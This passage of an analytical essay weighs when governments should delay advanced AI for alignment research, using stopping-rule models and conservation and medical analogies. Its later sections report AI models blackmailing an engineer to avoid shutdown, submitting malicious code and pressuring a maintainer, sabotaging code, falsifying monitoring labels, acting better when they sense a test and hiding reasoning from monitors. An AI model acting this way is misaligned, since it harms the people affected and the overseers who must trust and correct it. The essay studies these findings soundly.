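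Brown and colleagues built a model to help managers decide when to take an entire wild population into captivity. Each year of waiting gives conservation in the wild another chance to work and shows how fast the species is declining, but leaves fewer animals to rescue. The researchers assumed that captivity had a 75% chance of success and that a captive population was worth two-thirds as much as a wild one. They then applied the model to past records of four declining populations, using only the data available at each date.

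| Population | When the model recommended captivity | What happened in the wild |
|---|---|---|
| Christmas Island pipistrelle | Six years before the count reached zero | It died out |
| Vaquita | 2006 | It continued to decline |
| North American wood turtle | 1990 | The population vanished two years later |
| Northern hairy-nosed wombat | 1985 | It began to recover that same year |

Managers following the model would probably have started the pipistrelle rescue even before the 2006 proposal. But they would also have captured all the wombats just as the population began to recover, and some might have died. Brown and colleagues chose several of their figures arbitrarily and did not intend the dates as judgments of past managers. More usefully, they conclude that managers should decide in advance what would trigger a capture, because political pressure makes capture easy to postpone. The trigger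 depends on what managers have tried and for how long, as well as on the number of animals.

Sometimes people can learn without postponing action. In *Active adaptive conservation of threatened species in the face of uncertainty*, McDonald-Madden, Probert and colleagues (2010) considered Tasmanian devils with a contagious facial cancer. Managers could remove the visibly sick animals, remove all the adults or do nothing. Experts disagreed about how long an infected animal looked healthy. With two separate populations, managers could try different approaches and use the results to improve later decisions. AI developers can also learn from models already in use, but they can't test the launch of a possibly catastrophic system this way, because there is no separate world in which to hold it back.

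A government that delays AI while it learns is in a better position than the officials on Christmas Island, because the delay itself holds off the danger. If governments instead spend years studying whether to delay while developers keep building, they are much closer to the officials' position. Someone may launch the system they were worried about before they decide. If developers are close to launching, a government that wants to find out first has to stop the launch before it has the answer.

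### What would count as evidence about alignment

A result changes an estimate of whether alignment is tractable only if the result is more likely in one case than in the other. In the staged example, progress was eight times as likely if alignment was tractable, so it raised the government's credence from 20% to 67%. Suppose the government relied instead on a safety test that models would pass 90% of the time if alignment was tractable and 80% if it was not. A pass would raise its credence only to 22%. Paying for a year to get the test result, and continuing after a pass, would leave the government 0.68 worse off on average than launching now.

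A test is probably about this weak if a model can pass because it recognises that it is being tested or because its developers trained it on similar questions. A stronger test is one that a bad method would usually fail. For example, one team could secretly train a model to pursue a harmful goal and ask another team to find and remove it. Researchers could also develop a method on a weak model, predict how well it would work on a much more capable one, and then test that prediction without adjusting the method. Safety tests could supply such evidence repeatedly during a delay, and Bostrom has modelled this possibility.

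People will still disagree about what the results mean. Someone who thinks alignment becomes hard only when AI can outwit the people checking it would expect good results from today's models whether or not alignment is tractable, so those results should barely change their mind. Someone who expects the same methods to keep working as models improve should find good results much more encouraging. Before paying for a delay, a government could ask both what result would change their estimates, and fund the experiments on which their predictions differ most.

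A serious attempt that fails is also informative, as the year without progress was in the example. A proof that no method could work would be stronger evidence, if its assumptions held for the systems that developers wanted to build.

The evidence also has to reach people who are willing to act on it. If a government would launch after a year's delay regardless of what researchers found, their findings would be worthless for that decision. The government could reduce this risk by announcing before the delay which results would lead it to keep delaying and which would lead it to launch, much as Brown and colleagues recommend for captures.

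In Pindyck's factory example, the owner learns the new price just by waiting, but finding out whether alignment is tractable takes research. A government that delayed for a year without funding that research might learn other things, such as whether rival countries would keep their promises. But it would still think alignment had a 20% chance of being tractable, and it would be 1 worse off. If it kept delaying in the hope of learning more, still without funding research, it could lose another 1 every year and get no closer to an answer.

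## When to stop after years without success

Alignment could remain unsolved after years of delay, even with plenty of research. Each year of failure makes it more likely that nobody will ever succeed, but success could still be a year away. A government therefore needs a stopping rule, fixed in advance, for when to give up.

### The simplest rule

Suppose a problem is either solvable or impossible. If it is solvable, success arrives at a constant rate of *λ* a year, so the average wait is 1/*λ* years. Let *q*₀ be the probability we initially assign to the problem being solvable.

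A solvable problem stays unsolved for *t* years with probability e^(−*λt*), while an impossible one certainly does. By Bayes' rule, the belief after *t* years without success is:

*q*(*t*) = *q*₀e^(−*λt*) / (*q*₀e^(−*λt*) + 1 − *q*₀)

If success brings a one-off gain *G* and each year of trying costs *c*, the effort is worth continuing as long as:

*q* × *λ* × *G* > *c*

The left side is the expected gain per year of further effort. People don't need to look further ahead, because their belief that the intervention is feasible can only fall until they succeed. If further effort isn't worth its cost now, it will be even less worthwhile later.

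Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment is solvable, *λ* is 0.2, success is worth 20 and each year of delay costs 1. The government should stop when its belief falls to 1/(0.2 × 20), or 25%. Without success, its odds fall from 1:1 to 1:3 in ln 3/0.2, or about 5.5, years. At the outset, the chance of succeeding within that time is one in three.

| Give up after | Chance of success by then | Expected cost | Expected value compared with launching now |
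|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 23% | 2.63 | 1.88 |
| 5.5 years | 33% | 4.41 | 2.25 |
| 8 years | 40% | 6.00 | 1.99 |
| 10 years | 43% | 7.16 | 1.48 |
| 20 years | 49% | 12.45 | −2.64 |

The exact stopping date matters little unless the government waits far too long. A government that waits eight years loses only about 0.26 compared with the best plan, but one that waits 20 years would have done better to launch immediately. These figures are based on the assumption that launching after a failed delay is as good as launching at the start, apart from the losses from the delay itself.

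This rule depends on the value of success, unlike the rule that a treatment is futile after 100 failures. Increasing that value extends the effort by less than one might expect, because the belief that the intervention is feasible eventually falls exponentially. If success were worth 1,000 times as much, the government should give up after about 41 years.

The rule also applies to problems that are solvable but slow. If *λ* is below 0.05, so that success takes more than 20 years on average, the delay is not worthwhile even for a government that is certain alignment is solvable. The need for much more time is therefore also a reason to stop, even though supporters of a failing effort can always argue, perhaps rightly, that it just needs longer.

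### Why a low belief calls for a test

A government that starts with a 20% belief that the intervention is feasible should not begin this effort, because the expected gain is 0.2 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.8 a year, less than the cost of 1. Yet in the previous section, a government with the same belief was right to pay for one year of research and continue only if it saw progress.

Unlike the researchers in that example, the government cannot get good news before success, so each year without success makes it more pessimistic.

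Suppose a quick test costing 1 could settle whether the problem is solvable. If it is, the government can keep going until it succeeds, which takes five years on average and leaves it 20 − 5 = 15 better off. If it isn't, the government launches at once. With a 20% belief, the test is worth:

0.2 × 15 − 1 = 2

The test is worth buying at any belief above about 7%, whereas the open-ended effort is worth starting only above 25%.

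### Waiting for someone else to pay

Economists study a similar problem with an imaginary slot machine that has two arms. The safe arm pays a steady income. The risky arm pays lump sums at random times if it is good and never pays if it is bad. In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) analyse the case where several players have such machines, the risky arms are either all good or all bad, and each player can see the others' results. One of their examples is health authorities in different places deciding how many patients should get a new drug.

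A good arm in this model goes on paying after the first success, so it is worth trying at a lower belief than in the one-off case. If *N* players cooperate, they should stop when their belief falls to:

*p** = *μs* / ((*μ* + *N*)(*g* − *s*) + *μs*)

Here *s* is the yearly income from the safe arm, *g* is the average yearly income from a good risky arm, and *μ* is the discount rate divided by *λ*. Suppose the safe arm pays 1 a year, a good risky arm pays 20 about once every five years, and the discount rate is 5%. A player acting alone should keep trying the risky arm until the probability that it is good falls to 6.25%. Starting from 50%, that would take 13.5 years without success. If success paid only once, the player should stop at 25%.

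Five cooperating players should keep trying until their belief that the intervention can succeed falls to 1.6%, because all five learn from each attempt. Together they would put in about 21 player-years of effort over roughly four calendar years.

Self-interested players put in much less effort. Keller and colleagues show that when they all follow the same strategy, they give up at 6.25%, as a single player would. Together they put in only 13.5 player-years, whether there are two of them or 50. They also take longer, because each spends part of the time on the safe arm and leaves the experimenting to others.

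Taking turns helps because the players learn faster the more evenly they share the burden of experimenting. If they swap roles more and more often as they approach the end, they can do nearly the ideal amount, but they will still do it too slowly.

*Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010) discusses another reason to persist. A pioneer's results may bring others back to the risky arm, and the pioneer can then learn from what they find. This cannot happen in the 2005 model, because everyone learns all they need to know from the first success. It could happen in alignment research, where an encouraging but inconclusive result might persuade other countries to contribute.

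The model fits published alignment research fairly well, since any government can use results that another has paid for, but it fits the delay less well. In the model, a player who chooses the safe arm does the others no harm, whereas a country that launches dangerous AI while others wait could cause the disaster the delay was meant to prevent.

### Tigers that nobody has seen

Conservation managers face a harder version of the problem because they may not know whether the species they are protecting still exists. In *Should I Spread My Risk or Concentrate My Efforts*, McDonald-Madden, Chades and colleagues point out that managers can keep protecting animals that have already disappeared, or give up while some are still alive.

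Chades, McDonald-Madden and colleagues (2008), in *When to stop managing or surveying cryptic threatened species*, looked for the best way to balance these two errors, using a population of Sumatran tigers as their example. Each year managers can protect the tigers, survey them with camera traps or do nothing. Chadès, Pascal and colleagues (2021), in *A primer on partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs)*, give the figures:

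| Choice for the year | Chance that the tigers die out | Chance of seeing surviving tigers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect | 5.8% | 1% | 18.8 |
| Survey | 10% | 78% | 10.8 |
| Do nothing | 10% | 1% | 0 |

A surviving population is worth 175.1 a year in the same units, partly because visitors pay to enter the park. The primer's method finds the best choice for each level of belief that the tigers are still there. Managers should protect the tigers first, switch to surveying if years pass without a sighting, and give up and spend the money elsewhere if the surveys also find nothing.

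The order makes sense because when the tigers are almost certainly there, a survey would probably confirm what managers already thought, and the tigers would go a year without protection. Later, the managers are less sure, so a survey is more likely to change what they do.

By these figures, managers learn little from not seeing tigers when nobody is looking for them. If they know the tigers are there and then protect them for ten years without a sighting, their belief that the tigers survive drops to 53%, and almost all of the drop comes from the yearly risk of extinction. By contrast, a single survey that finds nothing lowers a 50% belief to 15%, and a second lowers it to 3%.

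Protection is worth paying for even when managers believe the tigers are probably gone. It raises the tigers' chance of surviving the year by about four percentage points. Chadès and colleagues calculate that a surviving population is worth about 1,485, counting discounted future years, if managers can always tell whether it is there. If the tigers are still there, the extra protection is therefore worth about 59 a year, roughly three times its cost. Without surveys, managers should continue until their belief that the tigers survive falls to about a third, which would take around 17 years without a sighting. If managers can survey, it is worth switching from protection sooner.

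In a press release from the University of Queensland (2008), McDonald-Madden said that managers should often protect an unseen species for much longer than the team had expected. Chadès added that they should probably give up on a site if they can't find the species after seven or more years. Their colleague Hugh Possingham thought Australians should have protected the thylacine, or Tasmanian tiger, from bait and guns for at least another 20 years. McDonald-Madden's and Chadès's advice may both be right, since giving up on one site is a much smaller loss than giving up on the last members of a species.

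The right number of years before stopping depends on the figures for each species. Researchers later turned the model into a web application for managers in New South Wales.

Treating an unseen population as extinct can be a serious mistake. *Allocating conservation resources between areas where persistence of a species is uncertain* (McDonald-Madden, Chadès and colleagues, 2011) compared plans for managing two tiger populations over 20 years. When the tigers were very hard to see, plans that assumed managers always knew whether tigers were present did up to 90% worse than plans that did not. *Partial observability and management of ecological systems* (Williams and Brown, 2022) cites work on a similar mistake in the Argentine hake fishery, where harvest rules that treated estimates of fish numbers as exact could lead to collapse.

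### When failure to find something means little

The tiger model requires managers to know how likely a survey is to detect the animals. *Optimal Learning and Management of Threatened Species* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) drops this requirement. In its model, managers protect and survey a species while learning how easy it is to detect and how fast it is declining.

Researchers applied the model to the Hainan gibbon, the world's rarest primate. The Smith School of Business reports that only 29 were known in 2018, all in a small part of one reserve on the Chinese island of Hainan. Observers have since found others well outside that area. These small groups are at greater risk of extinction, so finding them is urgent, but a survey will detect them only if it is in the right place at the right time.

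Wang and colleagues found that places where nobody has ever seen the species can be more likely to contain it than places where people used to see it. An invented example of two forests shows how this could happen. In the first, surveyors used to see gibbons often, so they know that a survey detects them 80% of the time when they are present. The surveyors start out 90% confident that gibbons are there, but after two surveys without a sighting their confidence drops to 26%.

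Nobody has ever seen gibbons in the second forest, and surveyors start out 50% confident that any live there. The detection rate may be 80%, but it is equally likely to be only 10% because the trees are so dense. After two surveys without a sighting, the surveyors are still 30% confident. The second forest is now slightly more likely than the first to contain gibbons, although it started with a much lower probability. But another survey would be much more likely to find gibbons in the first forest (21%) than in the second (4%), because any gibbons in the second are probably very hard to see.

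Alignment research has the same difficulty. If a method that has often worked on weaker models suddenly stops working on stronger ones, researchers learn a good deal from the failure. They learn much less from years without progress on a question that nobody has known how to study, because they might have made none even if the question had an answer.

### Agreeing on a limit before treatment starts

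Intensive care units use a stopping rule called a time-limited trial. *Admission to intensive care* describes how the medical staff and the patient or family agree to try treatment for a fixed period. The staff then continue treatment if the patient has responded and withdraw it if it is failing.

The trial gives staff time to see how the patient responds, which makes their predictions more reliable. It also gives families time to understand the situation and get to know the staff, whereas they might otherwise have to decide quickly during a crisis.

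In a survey of Californian intensive care staff, *Perceptions of the appropriateness of care in California adult intensive care units*, 77% supported offering limited trials to patients who had several illnesses or were already in poor health. Only 39% said this was already happening.

Chang, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *Time-Limited Trials Among Critically Ill Patients With Advanced Medical Illnesses*, planned a study of whether such trials could reduce treatment that did patients no good. Their 2021 results covered 209 patients at three public hospitals in California. After the hospitals trained doctors to make time-limited trials the usual approach, the median stay in intensive care fell from 8.7 days to 7.4, and fewer patients went on ventilators. The share of patients who died in hospital stayed at about 58%.

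This is encouraging because patients spent less time in intensive care and there was no sign that more of them died. But with about 100 patients in each period, the study could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points in the death rate. The hospitals may also have changed in other ways between the two periods.

A time limit is useful only if patients who are going to recover would usually show signs of recovery before the limit is reached. A limit of 37 hours would be too short for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest, since many of those who recover take longer to wake.

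### Stopping a drug trial early

Researchers running a drug trial often look at the results partway through. If the trial is unlikely to succeed, they may stop it for futility, which spares patients a useless drug and frees money for other research. They commonly base the decision on conditional power, the chance that the finished trial will succeed given the results so far and an assumption about how well the drug works.

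Suppose half of all patients with an illness improve without treatment, and researchers hope a drug will raise this to 60%. They plan to treat 100 patients and will count the trial as a success if at least 60 improve. After 50 patients, only 24 have improved, so at least 36 of the remaining 50 must improve for the trial to succeed. Even if the drug works as well as the researchers hope, the chance of success is about 5%. If 28 of the first 50 had improved, the chance would be 34%.

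A rule to stop when conditional power is below 20% would end the trial if 26 or fewer of the first 50 patients improved. It would stop about two-thirds of trials of useless drugs at the halfway point, saving a great deal of effort. It would also stop about 16% of trials of drugs that worked as well as hoped, but most of those trials would have failed anyway. The rule would prevent a success in only about 1.5% of all trials of such drugs.

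The rule is less reliable when its assumptions are wrong. For example, in March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after a futility analysis of 1,748 patients who had had time to finish 18 months of treatment by the end of 2018. The analysis combined data from both trials to predict the outcome of each, which assumed that the drug worked about equally well in both.

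More results had come in by the time the trials stopped, and in October 2019 Biogen announced that one trial now looked like a success. Patients on the high dose in that trial had declined about 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, while high-dose patients in the other trial had done slightly worse than the placebo group. Biogen thought this was partly because more of the later patients had received the full high dose. Critics replied that one good result and one bad one could easily be due to chance.

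The argument over whether the drug worked was never settled. Outside advisers to the US regulator, the FDA, voted heavily against it in 2020. The FDA approved it the next year because it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024. Stopping the trials early had made the question harder to answer, because many patients never finished treatment.

So the later data contradicted the prediction but did not prove that the drug worked. Under a better rule, Biogen would have predicted each trial's result separately and waited for data it was about to receive anyway. Neither change would have required Biogen to continue indefinitely.

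### A stopping rule for an AI delay

A government could start by setting milestones. Suppose the government that gives alignment a 50% chance of being solvable sets one for the end of the second year. Researchers have an 80% chance of having reached it by then if alignment is solvable but still unsolved, and a 10% chance if alignment is impossible.

If researchers miss the milestone, the government's belief falls to 13%, well below the 25% at which it should stop, so it can give up three and a half years earlier than without the milestone. If they reach it, the belief rises to 84%, which would justify continuing for up to 14 more years without success. A milestone is therefore much more useful than a date alone, provided that researchers would be unlikely to reach it if alignment were impossible. Publishing a certain number of papers would be a bad milestone, because researchers could do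 that even if alignment were impossible.

The government still needs a deadline, because people can argue for years about whether researchers have reached a milestone. It also has to decide what happens if officials still disagree at the deadline. If the delay then ends automatically, developers who want to launch can win by dragging out the discussion, and if it continues automatically, opponents of AI can do the same.

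One compromise is a single short extension for a final review. In the example, six months would cost 0.5, and finding out that alignment was solvable would be worth 15. The review would be worth its cost if the chance of that discovery were at least 1 in 30. It would also allow time for results already on their way, as with aducanumab. Waiting for such results matters more for AI than for a drug, because a company can run another drug trial but a government may be unable to undo an AI launch.

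Someone must have the authority to decide when to stop. Alignment researchers whose jobs depend on the delay may overestimate progress, while developers waiting to launch may conclude too soon that the research has failed. Large drug trials often have an independent committee that reviews interim results, and a government could appoint a similar body before the delay starts. Its members would need to have access to the research and no stake in the outcome. They could recommend when to stop, though getting every country to follow the recommendation is a separate political problem.

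To prevent endless renewal, the committee should allow an extension only for evidence that the government said in advance would count. It should ignore the money and years already spent, since the stopping formula includes only the present belief and future gains and costs. It should be suspicious if researchers replace a missed milestone with an easier one. If they say that progress is slower than expected, they should have to give a new estimate of *λ*. In the example, an estimate below 5% a year would be a reason to end the delay.

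A government can also give up too early, and is most likely to do so when it delays AI but neglects the research. If only half the planned research takes place and *λ* falls from 0.2 to 0.1, each year without success is weaker evidence that alignment is impossible. But the delay still costs 1 a year. If the government puts the chance that alignment is possible at 50%, the expected gain from delay is also 1 a year, so the delay is no longer worth starting.

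If doubling the research doubled *λ* to 0.4, the government should give up after 4.9 years instead of 5.5, with a 43% chance of success by then. The expected value of the delay would rise from 2.25 to 5.07, before counting the cost of the extra research. A committee that finds the research badly underfunded should therefore ask the government to fund it promptly or end the delay, because extending the delay to make up for the missing research would cost more and achieve less.

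## What is known about whether alignment can be achieved

The examples so far have assumed a probability that alignment is tractable. To estimate it, a government has to ask whether alignment is possible in principle, whether researchers could achieve it in the time a delay would provide, and how much each extra year would help. There is much better evidence about today's models than about the far more capable ones that worry people most.

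### What the impossibility proofs rule out

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) used this result in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* to show that nobody can write a perfect detector of harmful programs. If somebody had such a detector, they could take any program T and write a new program that runs T in isolation and then harms people. The new program would be harmful only if T eventually stopped, so the detector would reveal whether T stops, which Turing proved no program can do for every T.

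Rice's theorem rules out a perfect test for any property of what programs do, unless every program has the property or none does. The theorem applies to alignment because some programs are aligned and others aren't.

These proofs are correct, but they concern a test that must work on every possible program. A developer needs only one capable system and good grounds for thinking it safe. Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that people can't fully control advanced AI, but even he accepts that a tic-tac-toe program is easy to verify.

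*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers build AI from parts they have already proved safe. It also describes a filter that checks each output against a rule and replaces any output that breaks the rule with a harmless one. The filter works with any model that is certain to stop, but someone has to write a rule that identifies harmful outputs, which may be as hard as alignment itself. Checking the model on every possible input beforehand is infeasible, because an input of 300 bits, about 37 letters of text, has more possible values than the observable universe has atoms.

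Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this kind of reply. They thought restricted programs would be useless as superintelligence, because a superintelligence would have to be able to run any program and take in the state of the whole world. This is the weakest step in their argument, because a system that can run any program can still refuse to run harmful ones, and its developers need to establish only what that one system will do.

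*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves. Even if developers have verified such a system today, no general method can determine whether it will still be safe after its next change. A second AI capable enough to audit the first would need auditing too. But Gumbau Mezquita accepts that developers may be able to verify one fixed system at one moment, and they could then allow only changes that come with a proof of safety. Such limits sacrifice some generality, speed or certainty. Developers might gladly accept that, since a system can lose some generality and still be very useful.

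*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses results by Turing and the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that powerful AI will be irreducibly unpredictable. Even if it is, it may still be possible to guarantee some properties of its behavior. Weaker players can't predict a strong chess program's moves, for example, but they can be sure that all of them will be legal.

The proofs do count against the way developers work now. To build a leading AI model, developers train a huge network and then test it, rather than assembling it from proven parts. The result is therefore closer to an arbitrary program than to tic-tac-toe, and no test can give them certainty. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reports that models that seem safe separately can be unsafe in combination, so testing models one at a time may also miss dangers.

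Partial safety is worth a great deal when deciding whether to delay. In the running example, cutting the catastrophe risk from 30% to 10% is worth 20, even though a 10% risk remains. Yampolskiy, by contrast, considers partial safety worthless against a threat to human existence, and wants certainty because the stakes are so high. He is right that nobody has proved alignment possible, but nobody has proved it impossible either.

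*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) examines how much communication people and AI systems need before they approximately agree on a set of objectives. Once there are enough objectives or participants, they need a large amount of communication no matter how much computing power they have, which makes instilling "all human values" in an AI impractical. For one person and one AI with a single objective and a loose standard of agreement, the paper calculates a number of steps that is 26 billion digits long.

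That number is an upper limit for one general method, and a better method or a more orderly problem might need far fewer steps. Alignment in the sense used here also doesn't require all human values, and preventing a catastrophe requires fewer still. The paper's more practical warning is that any finite set of training examples will leave out some rare and dangerous situations. The paper recommends concentrating oversight on the most dangerous cases instead of spreading it evenly.

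### Progress on today's models

Since no training set can include every situation, alignment depends heavily on whether good behaviour carries over to new ones. Anthropic tested models from several developers in fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe their search for training that would stop this behaviour.

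Researchers first trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on about 10,000 examples much like the tests, in which an AI declined to misbehave. The rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning carefully about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

The most efficient training examples, in which a person facing an ethical dilemma asked the AI for advice, were quite different from the tests. About 3 million tokens (word fragments) of these examples worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and reduced the rate of misbehaviour to about 1%. They also improved the model's behaviour in a separate, broader audit, where training on test-like examples did not reduce misbehaviour. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail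 from 65% to 19%. Improvements from this kind of training persisted after later training with rewards.

These results are good evidence that alignment training can carry over to situations unlike its examples. They are weaker evidence about more capable systems, because the experiments used older models and a few staged scenarios. The blackmail test was also meant to give policymakers something "visceral enough to land with people", according to a member of Anthropic's alignment team quoted by Willison (2026). A model may learn to avoid obvious blackmail long before it learns to avoid subtler harm.

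Later evidence from the same company is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) wrote in the December *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, which found that only some training carries over, but it suggests that developers can't yet rely on choosing the kind that does.

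Released models still misbehave outside staged dilemmas. Lindsey mentions attacks on real people and computer systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in October that newer Claude models attacked less often when it replayed the scenario, but more often said they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model thinks the situation is real.

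Anthropic has published case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, helped with fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI. These show that such behaviour happens, but not how often.

One common way of monitoring models is getting harder. Developers often look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

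Researchers hope to get around this through interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a model. But Lindsey's team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work to research that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. More practical research may well do more good in the short run, but a government shouldn't count on anyone fully understanding a leading model during a five-year delay.

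### Where researchers disagree

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, the methods of the time were nearly enough to make advanced AI safe. In the intermediate one, catastrophe was plausible, but a great deal of research could prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody could control an AI far more capable than people, and Anthropic's job would be to gather evidence of this and warn the world not to build one.

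Anthropic's researchers have since reported progress but have not ruled out the pessimistic scenario. Kutasov and colleagues still call the alignment of superintelligent AI an unsolved problem, while Amodei believes that safe AI is possible. A critic says in *What could be more topical on the EAF* that Anthropic committed to acting as if the pessimistic scenario might be true, but has behaved more like an ordinary developer racing to build stronger models.

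A delay helps most in the intermediate scenario, because research cannot help in the pessimistic one and the optimistic one has little risk to remove. If launching now carried only a 6% risk of catastrophe and a five-year delay were certain to remove two-thirds of it, the gain would be 4, less than the loss of 5 from waiting. Good news about alignment can therefore weaken the case for a delay.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks the problem looks increasingly solvable. His *Alignment is not solved* (2026) relies mainly on automated audits, in which one AI tries to get a model to misbehave and another judges the result. Claude models released in September and November 2025 did much better than those released in May, and models from OpenAI and Google also improved. Leike worried that the models might be behaving well only because they recognised the audits. But when his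 colleagues removed training data that had made one model more suspicious of tests, the model became less suspicious and behaved better.

Leike admits that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what today's models do. But he argues that to align superintelligence, people only need an AI that is about as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do the rest.

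Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the same company, also wants to automate the research, but doubts that this avoids the hard part of alignment. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he agrees that current models are fairly well aligned. He thinks this is weak evidence about future models, because the misbehaviour researchers have fixed was easy to detect. Training an AI to pursue long-term goals, such as running a business, could reward it for gaining power and hiding its intentions. Developers had done little of this training when he wrote. If they need to solve that problem before they can trust an automated researcher, they can't rely on the researcher to solve it.

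One reader replied to Hubinger's post that today's AI had already provided evidence about the hard part of alignment, by showing that intelligence need not look like ruthless optimisation. This is a fair point against anyone who expected all capable AI to be ruthless, but it is weaker against Hubinger, who expects the danger to come from a kind of training that developers had barely begun.

Nate Soares, a longtime pessimist, fears that an AI's abilities may suddenly extend to many new areas while its alignment does not. But in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he wrote that his pessimism came largely from seeing almost nobody work on what he considers the central part of the problem, aiming a powerful AI at any chosen goal. He did not attribute it to the technical problem being extraordinarily difficult. He later reviewed a range of research plans and explained why he thought most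 of them missed the central part. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes, once thought the problem was more likely to be solvable but not solved in time than to be impossible.

So some of the best-known pessimists would give at least some possible research programmes more than a negligible chance of success. If Soares is right, refining current methods for five years would achieve little, but working on the central problem for that long might achieve a lot.

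### The numbers people have given

Researchers have published many estimates of the risk of catastrophe but few of how far research could reduce it. The surveys cited in the first section, for example, asked about risk.

In early 2024 Hubinger estimated the chance of catastrophe from three separate dangers: 20–25% from training on long-term goals, 10–15% from training that accidentally favours a badly behaved character, and 5–10% from the initial training on text. He has since lowered the last figure to 1–5%. If the three dangers are independent, the chance that at least one proves catastrophic is now about 29–39%. This is close to the 30% risk in the running example, but it doesn't measure tractability, because Hubinger doesn't say how much five more years would lower the risk.

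An estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, is more relevant. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he thinks the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% if governments coordinated internationally and invested heavily in safety, and he calls the risk "very elastic" to effort. In the running example, the risk starts at 30% and would be 10% even if alignment were certain to be tractable, so someone who accepted both that starting risk and Greenblatt's 7% would have to be more optimistic than the example allows. But Greenblatt's 7% assumes that the world tries very hard, and a government would have to judge how likely its own delay was to involve a similar effort.

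### How much an extra year would help

In 2023 OpenAI announced a team, co-led by Jan Leike, that would try to work out how to align superintelligent AI within four years (AXRP, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023). The company disbanded the team the following year, so its failure to finish is weak evidence of whether four years would have been enough.

Progress since then seems very uneven. In about six months of 2025, people greatly reduced the misbehaviour they could recognise. But Leike reports little progress on what he calls "hard fuzzy tasks", where even experts struggle to judge whether an answer is good. His team had focused its research for much of that year on overseeing more capable AI on such tasks, and didn't know why the methods hadn't helped.

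An extra year could therefore bring large improvements on the tests researchers already have but almost no progress on the problem that matters most for superintelligence. Mathematics is an exception, because a computer can check a long proof that few people understand. No equivalent check exists for a plan to run a company or an argument that a new AI is safe.

AI may speed up alignment research. By January 2026 Claude was writing almost all of the research code for Anthropic's alignment work. In an informal poll a few weeks earlier, alignment managers at the company had said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If a team with 75% to 90% of its people can do as much with AI as the full team could without it, the tools make each person about 11% to 33% more productive. Today's models are stronger, so the gain is probably larger now.

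It is less clear that AI can speed up the fuzzy part. Leike suggests having models repeat important experiments many times to check the results. A reader replied that copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent scientists. Errors of judgement can also occur at every stage of a project, including in code that looks routine. These problems are a serious objection to relying on automation alone, though developers could reduce them by having people and unrelated models check the work.

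A delay would help more if developers also stopped training more capable models while it lasted. Researchers could then study systems whose work they can still follow, and deliberately create small examples of the dangers Hubinger describes. If developers kept training more capable models in private, part of each year's safety research would go into keeping up with them.

### A defensible range

In the running example, alignment counts as tractable if five years of research would remove about two-thirds of the catastrophe risk. The chance that alignment is possible in principle seems high, perhaps 80% to 95%, because the impossibility proofs concern general tests and perfect guarantees. The estimate shouldn't be higher, because nobody has aligned a system far more capable than people and there may be an obstacle no one has found.

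If alignment is possible, the chance of enough progress in five well-funded years might be 35% to 70%. The low end reflects how little progress there has been on tasks people can't judge, and the high end reflects how quickly simple methods have improved current models. Multiplying this range by the chance that alignment is possible gives roughly 30% to 65%.

These figures are judgements, and a reasonable person could choose one outside the range. Someone who shares Soares's view of current research might choose a figure below 30%, unless the delay came with a very different research programme. The range also assumes that governments pay for the research and that the delay lasts five years. On those assumptions, even the low end of the range is slightly above the 25% break-even point in the original example.

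Another perfect score on the blackmail test, or another proof that no method can verify every program, should hardly change the estimate. It should rise if researchers found a way for people to catch serious errors in work they couldn't judge unaided, or could reliably use interpretability to expose bad intentions that a model had kept out of its written reasoning. It should fall if models repeatedly stopped behaving well in new situations as developers trained them on longer tasks, or if several well-funded attempts at the fuzzy tasks made no progress.

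Researchers could substantially change estimates of whether alignment is tractable with one experiment, in which they train small models to pursue long-term goals in simulated businesses and test whether the best current methods keep them honest in new situations. Suppose the methods would succeed 70% of the time if alignment is tractable and 30% of the time if it is not. If a government initially puts the chance that alignment is tractable at 45%, success would raise that estimate to 66%, and failure would lower it to 26%, barely enough to justify the delay.

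## How long to delay AI while safety research continues

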